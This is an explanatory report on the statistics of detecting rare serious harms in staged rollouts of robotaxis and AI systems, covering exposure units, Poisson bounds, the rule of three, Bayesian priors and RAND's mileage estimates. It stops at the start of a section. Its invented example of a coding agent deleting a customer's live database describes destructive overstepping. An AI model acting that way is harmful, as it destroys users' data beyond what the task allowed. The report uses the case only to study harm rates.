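# Detecting rare serious harms during the staged rollout of robotaxis and AI systems

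## Stages, exposure and the rate of harm

A staged rollout releases a new system in steps, each with a limit on who can use it, how many people can use it, or where. Robotaxi companies usually start with a safety driver behind the wheel in part of one city, then remove the driver, then add vehicles and cities. AI developers often give a new model or agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) to a small group of customers before releasing it to everyone. Both hope to find dangerous faults early, while those faults can hurt only a few people.

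When a stage ends without serious harm, someone must decide whether the next one can be larger. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask whether 1,000 vehicle-kilometres of safe driving justify 90% confidence that the next 100 kilometres will be safe, or the next 1,000. They warn that intuition is unreliable for such problems.

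California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they apply for commercial deployment. Under the rules in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of light-duty vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and write a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The rules set no numerical limit on risk. The department can revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", but the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the regulations never define the phrase.

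Developers cannot wait for certainty about safety before deploying at scale. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only driving at scale can settle how safe the cars are, but doubt about their safety is a reason not to drive at scale. A test record with no fatal failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a mediocre car will usually have none either. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), most companies whose cars come anywhere near the safety target will see no fatal failures in testing.

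A *stage* is a period of rollout with a set limit on who can use the system, how many people can use it, or where they can use it. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a harm could occur. The *harm rate* is the expected number of harms of a defined kind per unit of exposure. The *benchmark rate* is the rate we compare it with, usually that of whatever the new system replaces.

For robotaxis, all of these are fairly concrete. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes its crashes and its rider-only miles, which are those driven with no human driver in the vehicle. Through June 2026, its vehicles had about 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with the company's benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas.

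In an AI stage, a developer might give a coding agent to 10,000 customers for a month (the numbers here are invented). The customers give it 200,000 tasks, during which it takes 10 million actions (commands, file edits and messages). In one task it deletes a customer's live database. The developer can estimate a harm rate of one per 200,000 tasks, but only very roughly, because the estimate is based on a single event. A benchmark is harder to find. It could be the previous version of the agent or human engineers doing the same jobs, but someone would have to measure how often engineers delete databases.

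### The choice of unit

That one deletion is also one harm per 10,000 users, or one per 10 million actions. Each rate suits a different decision. If customers in the next stage give the agent much longer tasks, the rate per task will probably rise even though the rate per action stays the same, and a manager tracking the rate per task would think the agent had got worse.

Real rates also depend heavily on whether they are measured per user or per message. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. These are signs of distress in the user, not harm caused by the chatbot. The suicide figures, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, can't be usefully compared in this way because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while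 the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists three possible units of exposure for medical AI: every output of the model, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient encounter during which it was running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which nobody looks at, so counting outputs makes almost any system look safe. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, conclude more generally that exposure is part of what one is evaluating, rather than a correction to apply afterwards.

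Santoro thinks the problem largely doesn't apply to vehicles. That is true of the denominator, miles, but less true of the numerator. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so, as Waymo explains, the fair comparison is with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look more than 70% worse. Counting injured people can mislead in a subtler way. As a fleet grows, more crashes will involve two of its own vehicles, so the number of injured people per fleet mile falls even if each vehicle crashes as often as before. In a staged rollout, the rate would therefore appear to improve from one stage to the next through growth alone.

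Some AI harms have no natural unit of exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded miles for self-driving cars, but for deepfakes it substitutes the number of GitHub users who had starred eight popular deepfake code repositories, giving less weight to older stars. This number is a proxy for how many people might have the tools, but only a weak proxy for how many deepfakes they make.

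The rate of harm is also distinct from the total, because a safer system can still do more harm if a larger stage gives it many more users. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It estimates that in 2024 American users had 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that in 2025 they had 12 million. The number in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate fell from 60% to about 33%, while the total grew by two thirds. These are rough estimates that extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot.

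### Defining the harm before counting it

Using "failed to discourage" as the criterion for counting an event is a choice, and a researcher who counted only deaths would get a far smaller number and a different rate. Mengesha and colleagues suggest fixing such choices in one sentence of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the event to count and T the period. The sentence should be written before the stage begins, because a manager who has already seen the events will be strongly tempted to decide that the worst one was a special case.

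A usable definition of serious harm needs to be detailed. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category, for example, covers any crash in which the police report marks at least one person, inside or outside the Waymo vehicle, as killed or as having an incapacitating injury. The category includes deaths because a system that caused deaths but hardly any serious injuries would look very safe if only serious injuries were counted. The rate also depends heavily on the severity threshold. Over the same miles, Waymo's vehicles had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against 0.01 with a serious one.

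The human benchmark has to use the same definition and conditions as the robotaxi data. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million Waymo miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) matched human driving to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a company that moves its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco faces a benchmark nearly four times as high.

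### The Poisson model

Even with perfect definitions, the number of harms in a stage depends partly on luck. The usual way to describe that luck is the Poisson distribution. Multiply the harm rate by the exposure to get m, the number of harms one would expect on average. The probability of seeing exactly k harms is then

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. For zero harms the formula shrinks to e^(−m).

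Waymo (2026) reported 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, where typical human drivers would have had about 1.2. With m = 1.2, the formula gives a 30% chance of no crashes, 36% of one, 22% of two and 12% of three or more. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had no serious-injury crashes almost one time in three. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in the city, still without such a crash, and the same calculation puts the chance of that for a fleet no safer than human drivers at about 15%.

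The model rests on three assumptions, and real stages strain all of them.

The first assumption is a constant rate, but software, routes, weather and users all change. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too little data in each part. If harms are independent, their pooled count still follows a Poisson distribution when the rate drifts, with m as the sum of the changing rate over the stage. But the resulting estimate is an average over the past, and the next stage may run on different software in a different city.

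The next assumption is independence, meaning that one harm makes another neither more nor less likely. Bishop and colleagues treat each trip, or each mile, as a separate trial with the same small chance of a mishap, which gives nearly the same numbers as the Poisson formula. They concede that successive miles are not really independent but judge the approximation tolerable when mishaps are rare. The approximation is more doubtful for an AI agent, because thousands of copies may encounter the same faulty instruction on the same afternoon. Defining the unit of harm carefully removes some of the dependence. For example, a crash that injures three people is one event if the report counts crashes rather than injuries.

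Dependence between tests can also weaken the evidence from a clean record. A long run of successes may mean that the system is safe, or that the tests were so alike that passing one meant passing them all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor takes the second possibility seriously, more failure-free tests can eventually lower the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below a given bound. The exception is when the software might be entirely free of faults.

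The last assumption is that someone sees every harm. If people notice only half, the system will look half as dangerous as it is. Abraham and colleagues call the earliest phase of any AI harm "no evidenced occurrence" and stress that this label reflects the limits of detection and reporting. Robotaxis have sensors, and their operators have a legal duty to report incidents, but a harmful conversation with an AI system may leave no trace outside the chat.

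### What a 95% bound means

The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the highest rate at which there would still be at least a 5% chance of seeing no more harms than the stage produced. When a stage produces no harms, the bound is about three divided by the exposure, a shortcut known as the rule of three. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles without a serious crash give a bound of about 0.55 per million miles, which is about two and a half times the human benchmark there of 0.22.

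After a stage with no harms, it is more honest to report a one-sided bound (the rate is below this value) than to estimate the rate by dividing harms by miles. That estimate would be zero, which Bishop and colleagues note is probably too optimistic.

The "95%" describes the method. If many companies ran stages and each calculated a bound this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rates, provided the assumptions held. Once a stage has produced a bound, the true rate is either below it or it isn't. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, makes this point in a footnote. Waymo explains a significant result by saying "we are 95% confident the result is not due to chance", which is the common misreading. The test shows only that if the two rates were equal, a difference this large would turn up less than 5% of the time. This mistake doesn't undermine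 Waymo's main result, where the gap is very wide, but it could badly mislead someone interpreting a borderline result.

Estimating the probability that the rate is low requires Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability assigned before the stage and updates it with the stage's data. The starting probability can strongly affect how many miles are needed. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation for fatal crashes in which an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target needs about a quarter of the miles required by the classical method. Neither 95% classical confidence nor a 95% Bayesian probability accounts for missed crashes or a badly matched benchmark.

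### Three questions about one stage

People who ask whether a stage is "big enough" may mean any of three things.

The chance of seeing at least one harm during a stage is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of harms in that stage. This chance depends on the true rate of harm, which nobody knows. If a car causes serious crashes exactly as often as the human drivers in Waymo's overall benchmark, the chance of seeing at least one such crash over one of California's 50,000-mile phases is about 1%. For a car ten times as dangerous, it is about 10%.

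Planners may instead want to know how low an upper bound on the rate of harm the stage can support. This is easy to confuse with the chance of seeing a harm because both calculations use the number three. If exposure equals three divided by a chosen rate, a system with that rate has a 95% chance of producing at least one harm, and seeing no harms puts the 95% upper bound at that rate. But a system with half that rate would still produce at least one harm more than three times in four, and the upper bound would then be above the chosen rate.

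Showing that the system is better than the benchmark takes the most exposure. The amount required depends on how much better the system is, so a planner has to guess the system's own rate in advance, as Kalra and Paddock do. It depends just as much on how common the harm is. Waymo's 5.4 million miles in Atlanta were enough to show significantly fewer injury crashes and airbag-deployment crashes than the human benchmark, but not enough to show a significant reduction in serious injuries, even though there were none. Waymo does not yet report a comparison for deaths alone, even with all its cities combined, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

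## What zero harms, or a few, can prove

The rule of three follows from a short calculation that works equally well for miles, patients, conversations or the actions of an AI agent.

Under the Poisson model, a system with harm rate r has a probability of e^(−rn) of getting through n units of exposure without a harm. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to exactly 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

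rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

r = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Exposure often comes in separate trials, such as patients or tasks, each of which either ends in harm or doesn't. If every trial has the same probability p of harm, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an exact bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and the bound is again about 3/n. After 10 clean trials, the exact bound is 25.9% and the rule of three gives 30%. After 100 trials, they give 2.95% and 3%, and after 1,000, 0.299% and 0.3%. The choice of formula makes no practical difference for the rare harms that matter in a staged rollout.

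*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the binomial version as a pass-or-fail test. To show that a probability is below 1 in 100, a tester needs 299 trials in a row without an event. A system with twice the permitted rate passes only about once in 400 attempts, but even a system with half the permitted rate passes only 22% of the time.

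### The origin of the rule

The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. The rule's best-known statement is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

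Doctors often had to interpret records with no bad outcomes, where the usual formula for a confidence interval does not work. The formula puts a margin of error around the observed proportion of patients harmed, but the margin depends on that proportion. When nobody is harmed, both are zero, so ten operations without harm would seem to prove that a procedure is perfectly safe. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), clinical researchers in this position commonly reported no interval at all.

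Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of the article's examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissues show up on scans) that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so this result is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer. It would take 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to bring the bound down to the old agent's risk.

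During the boom in endoscopic surgery, some surgeons claimed zero deaths or even zero complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

Even a large trial may be far too small to detect a very rare harm. In the drug-safety review's hypothetical example, 6,000 patients take a drug for six months each, which makes 3,000 patient-years. If no patient has liver failure, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000 patient-years. If the background rate is 1 in 100,000, the trial would still be compatible with the drug raising that rate to 100 times its normal level.

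The review also applies the rule to subgroups, where n is the number of patients in the subgroup. Suppose an AI developer has 3 million harm-free conversations, of which 30,000 were with teenagers (the numbers are invented). The upper bound on the rate of harm is 1 in a million conversations overall, but 1 in 10,000 for conversations with teenagers.

### When harms do occur

If a stage produces one harm, the upper bound is the rate at which the probability of seeing one harm or none falls to 5%. If m is the rate times the exposure, then e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05 at the upper bound, which gives m = 4.74. For two harms, the equation is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, which gives m = 6.30. Hanley's teaching table, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, explains how to find these values by trial and error. For k harms, m can also be calculated directly as half the 95th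 percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for particle physicists, lists the same limits.

| Harms in the stage | 95% upper bound (divide by exposure) | Upper bound as a multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.7 |

A single harm raises the bound by 58%. To return to the original bound, the developer needs 58% more exposure with no further harm.

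*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case in which a utility company wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software that shuts down its nuclear reactor in an emergency would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The company had a simulator that produced realistic demands, and everyone accepted that the software's response to each one could be judged correctly. It would need to run 4,603 demands without a failure, or 6,636 with one failure. The higher number assumes that nobody changes the software after the failure, but no regulator would accept leaving it unchanged in a reactor.

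A single harm is also very weak evidence of how low the rate might be. For the coding agent that deleted one customer's database in 200,000 tasks, the upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 42,000 tasks. A 95% lower bound, from the same kind of calculation, is about 1 in 3.9 million. The upper bound is more than 90 times the lower one, so a manager who has seen one deletion can't tell whether the agent is fairly dangerous or very safe but unlucky.

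Developers usually watch for many kinds of harm at once. If they watch for 20 kinds and see none, the bound of 3/n covers all 20 together, because it applies to their total rate. But if a few kinds do occur and the developers quote 3/n for each of the others, the chance that at least one of those bounds is too low can exceed 5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem. A simple and cautious fix is to divide the 5% equally among the 20 kinds, which gives each bound 99.75% confidence and raises it from 3/n to 6/n.

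### Confidence and required exposure

For a stage with no harms, the multiplier at confidence level C is −ln(1 − C), which is 0.69 for 50% confidence, 2.30 for 90%, 3.00 for 95% and 4.61 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula over the rule of three because it lets researchers choose their own confidence level. Going from 90% to 99% confidence only doubles the required exposure, whereas a bound ten times lower requires ten times the exposure.

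These multipliers are for one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, and its upper limit after no harms is 3.69/n. The published study *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* confuses the two by labeling 3/n a two-sided bound. *Statistics* warns that if researchers look at the data before choosing between an upper bound and a two-sided interval, the range they report will, for some true rates, contain the true rate less often than the stated 95%. A developer should therefore make that choice before the stage begins.

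The table gives the required exposure in whatever unit the rate uses. The last column allows for one harm.

| Rate to rule out | No harms, 90% confidence | No harms, 95% | No harms, 99% | One harm, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
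| 1 in 10 million | 23 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 230 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures for self-driving cars use the same arithmetic. The bottom row matches a civil aircraft requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They note that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. This implies roughly 100 million hours of operation, so the fleet would have to complete about thirty of these 30-year periods without a failure before its record alone could support the requirement.

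Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no existing method, or combination of methods, can validate complex software to ultra-high levels of reliability. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, sets out how many failure-free demands or hours of operation are needed to demonstrate a given level of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to the standard, ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

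### Bayesian versions of the bound

A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, treating every possible rate as equally plausible, gets the same number. After n units of exposure without harm, the probability density of the rate r is n·e^(−rn), so the probability that the rate is below u is 1 − e^(−un). Setting this to 95% gives u = 3/n. The Bayesian and classical bounds also agree when harms have occurred. For separate trials, with a flat prior on p between 0 and 1, Littlewood and Wright show that the Bayesian needs exactly one trial fewer than the classical statistician, or 4,602 demands for the reactor.

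The Bayesian 95% probability is only as believable as the prior. A flat prior on p puts half its weight on values above 0.5, which would mean that a contrast agent harms most patients. Winkler and colleagues point out that nobody would find that plausible.

The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for people who want to keep their own opinions out of the result. It is proportional to 1/√r, so it gives more weight to low rates. After zero harms, it cuts the multiplier from 3.00 to 1.92, which lowers the bound for the contrast agent from 1.8% to about 1.1% with no new data. Winkler and colleagues show that related priors, with still more weight near zero, can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. When there are no events, the choice among supposedly neutral priors has a large effect on the bound.

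Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, puts the chance of harm in the next trial after n clean trials at 1/(n + 2). For the contrast agent, that is 1 in 169, or 0.6%. The rule starts from the same flat prior and averages the possible rates, weighted by their probability after the clean trials. This average is much lower than the rule of three's upper bound, but it doesn't change that bound.

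Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects what people already know. For the new contrast agent, they suggest a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% bound is 0.11%, which is lower than the old agent's risk. Most of this reassurance comes from the prior, which gave the new agent a nearly 90% chance of being safer than the old one before anyone had received it. The 167 patients raise that chance only to about 96%. A developer with good evidence from similar earlier systems might be able to justify such a prior, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that works very differently from its predecessors.

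### Misreading the bound

People sometimes mistake 3/n for the likely rate, when it is close to the highest rate the data allow. Drug regulators come close to making this mistake in their guidance. According to the drug-safety review, they tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. If 3,000 patients took the drug in trials, a side effect that really affects 1 in 100,000 could be recorded as affecting 1 in 1,000.

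Overstating a rate isn't always cautious either, because a high estimate of a test's false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she tested positive for affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a chance below 2% that Casey had the disorder. Using the average rate from a prior that took account of expert advice gives about 5%.

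Littlewood and Wright warn of the opposite error. Once engineers are 99% confident that the reactor software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, they may treat 1 in 1,000 as its actual failure rate. That ignores the remaining 1% chance that the rate is higher, anywhere up to failure on every demand.

A run of n trials without harm also doesn't show that the next n will be safe. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that puts low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds, without heart monitors. The first 100 have no cardiac arrests, so the upper bound on the rate is 3%. At that rate, the next 100 patients would have three arrests on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, likewise state the rule of three as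 meaning that after no events among n patients, three events among another n would be quite possible. At a lower rate of 0.69/n, the hospital would have had an even chance of no arrests among its first 100 patients, but it would still have only an even chance of none among the next 100.

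## How large a stage must be to show a difference

A planner choosing the size of a stage has no record to interpret yet, so the calculation has to start from a guess at the harm rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing at least one harm in n units of exposure is 1 − e^(−rn). Setting this to 80% gives the exposure:

n = −ln(0.20)/r = 1.61/r

For a 95% chance of exposing a fault, n is 3.00/r. Suppose a fault makes an AI agent delete a customer's data once in 100,000 tasks. A stage of 161,000 tasks has an 80% chance of exposing it, and a stage of 300,000 tasks has a 95% chance. A stage of 100,000 tasks would miss it more than a third of the time.

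This calculation suits a developer who is looking for a fault, but one who wants permission to expand needs a stage that will probably show that harms are rare, if they are.

### How often a good system passes

The simplest test for expansion is to run the system for 3/r units of exposure, where r is now the highest permitted rate of harm, and to pass it only if it causes no harm. A system whose true rate is a fraction f of the permitted rate will cause 3f harms on average, and its chance of passing is e^(−3f). A system exactly at the permitted rate therefore has a 5% chance of passing, and one at half that rate has a 22% chance. Even a system at a tenth of the permitted rate has only a 74% chance. To have an 80% chance, a system must have a rate less than one-thirteenth of the permitted one.

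A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference. The zero-harm test has 22% power when a system's rate of harm is half the permitted rate.

Lengthening a zero-harm test makes a good system less likely to pass, because every extra mile or task is another opportunity for it to fail. If a regulator asks for 99% confidence instead of 95%, the required exposure grows from 3.00/r to 4.61/r, where r is the permitted rate of harm, and the chance of passing falls from 22% to 10% for a system with half that rate. A longer test can pass more good systems if it allows some harms. With 6.30/r units of exposure and up to two harms allowed, a system at the permitted rate still passes only 5% of the time, but a system with half that rate passes 39% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 97% of the time.

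A test can approve a bad system, which statisticians call a Type I error, or hold back a good one, a Type II error. The confidence level controls only the risk of approving a bad system. Researchers commonly choose 95% confidence and 80% power, though the mathematics doesn't require those numbers. With these choices, they accept a 5% chance of approving a system exactly at the limit and a 20% chance of holding back a system as good as they hope theirs is.

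Kalra and Paddock suggest that people may worry less about holding back a good system than about releasing a bad one, but Kalra and Paddock consider holding it back a serious error because it prolongs the risks that human drivers pose. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would save about nine lives for every billion miles it drove in their place. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask how policymakers should weigh smaller short-term risks against larger long-term gains. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument applies only if the cars really are safer, and small improvements are the hardest to demonstrate.

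### The RAND study

Smith estimated the exposure self-driving cars would need before Kalra and Paddock published the best-known attempt, their 2016 RAND report. Smith used the Poisson distribution to estimate that a car would need to drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it crashes less often than a human driver, and 300 million miles to show the same for fatal crashes. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports these numbers and gives figures for heavy trucks of 2.6 million miles for all crashes and 241 million for fatal ones. Human drivers crash less often per mile in trucks than in cars but have more fatal crashes, so automated trucks need more miles than cars for the first comparison and fewer for the second.

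Kalra and Paddock took their benchmarks from American driving in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To convert miles into years of driving, they assumed a fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. No known fleet was that large, and Google's 55 cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in six years.

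Kalra and Paddock first calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They used the exact form of the rule of three, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. To show this for deaths with 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock also plotted results for 50% confidence, which car makers sometimes use for individual components. That would cut the requirement to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

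They next asked how many miles it would take to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.96√x deaths, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of x. Setting this fraction to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If the cars' true death rate is the same as that of human drivers, 96 deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin to 10% would quadruple both the deaths and the miles needed.

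Finally, they asked how many miles would show that the cars are better than human drivers. Let H be the human rate and r the cars' true rate. The test succeeds if the cars' upper bound is below H. With 95% confidence, the exposure at which the expected result just meets that condition is

n = r × (1.645/(H − r))²

For cars with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, this gives 5 billion miles. But the actual number of deaths will be above its expected value about as often as below it, so the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the difference (50% power). Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the required distance to 11 billion miles.

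The study's main results, with the driving time for the imaginary fleet, were:

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
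| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show self-driving cars were safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot studies and regulation that adapts as evidence arrives.

Their calculations assume a constant failure rate. In the journal version, they add that developers will probably improve the cars along the way, so even more miles might be needed to prove the changed technology safe. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, explicitly states the same assumption for both the system and the way people use it. He still thinks the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident.

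A Bayesian assessor with strong prior evidence of safety can need only about a quarter of the failure-free miles otherwise required, but may need far more miles than other methods if deaths occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates that cars 20% safer than human drivers would cause about 43 deaths in RAND's 5 billion miles. If 43 deaths did occur, the paper's cautious Bayesian method would need 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods to support the same claim.

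Ten million miles is too short a distance to draw statistical conclusions about deaths or small improvements in safety, but it is enough to show a large reduction in injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million driverless miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80. Over the 7.14 million miles studied, Waymo had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20. Some of the publicity for the RAND study therefore went further than its results. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety and reliability.

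### Where the approximation fails

The formulas for precision and for improvement approximate the Poisson distribution with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Kalra and Paddock state that this is acceptable when more than 30 failures are expected, and their main examples easily meet that condition. For example, cars with a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers would cause about 99 deaths in 11 billion miles.

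But their chart extends to much larger improvements. Suppose the cars have 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, or 0.218 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence and 80% power, the formula gives

n = 0.218 × 10⁻⁸ × (2.487/(0.872 × 10⁻⁸))² ≈ 177 million miles

Human drivers would cause an average of 1.93 deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a probability of e^(−1.93), or about 15%, of causing none. Even zero deaths, the best possible result, would therefore fall well short of significance at the 5% level, so the stage could not achieve its purpose of showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

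The error comes from the formula's upper bound, (x + 1.645√x)/n. With no deaths, x is zero and so is the bound, so a car that had driven one mile without killing anyone would count as safer than human drivers. Doctors had the same problem with operations that harmed nobody. The approximation needs about 30 deaths, but the safer cars would cause only 0.39 on average in 177 million miles. The expected number falls below 30 for any improvement greater than about 31%. For improvements greater than about 74%, the formula gives fewer than 275 million miles, which contradicts Kalra and Paddock's own minimum for cars that never kill anyone.

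An exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution. The planner chooses the largest number of deaths, k, that will still count as a success. A fleet with the human death rate has only a 5% chance of passing if its expected number of deaths is 3.00 for k = 0, 4.74 for k = 1 or 6.30 for k = 2. These values also give the upper bounds for a finished stage. Dividing them by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives the distance the stage must cover.

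The safer fleet would cause a fifth as many deaths, on average, over the same distance. Its chance of passing is the probability of k deaths or fewer:

| Deaths allowed | Miles | Expected deaths in the safer fleet | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0.60 | e^(−0.60) = 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.95 | e^(−0.95) × (1 + 0.95) = 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 1.26 | e^(−1.26) × (1 + 1.26 + 1.26²/2) = 87% |

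The shortest exact test with at least 80% power therefore needs 578 million miles and allows up to two deaths. That is more than three times the distance the formula gives, and would take the imaginary fleet 26 years instead of eight. Because deaths come in whole numbers, power jumps from 75% with one death allowed to 87% with two, so no test has exactly 80%.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) uses this exact type of bound and notes that the RAND approach differs because it uses an estimated rate. The correction supports Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that 100 cars could not practically demonstrate any reduction in deaths between 5% and 90%, because the exact requirements for large reductions are several times higher than theirs.

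### Why large improvements are cheaper to prove

The same exact method gives the exposure needed to show other improvements. All the figures are for 95% confidence, at least 80% power, and a single test at the end of the stage.

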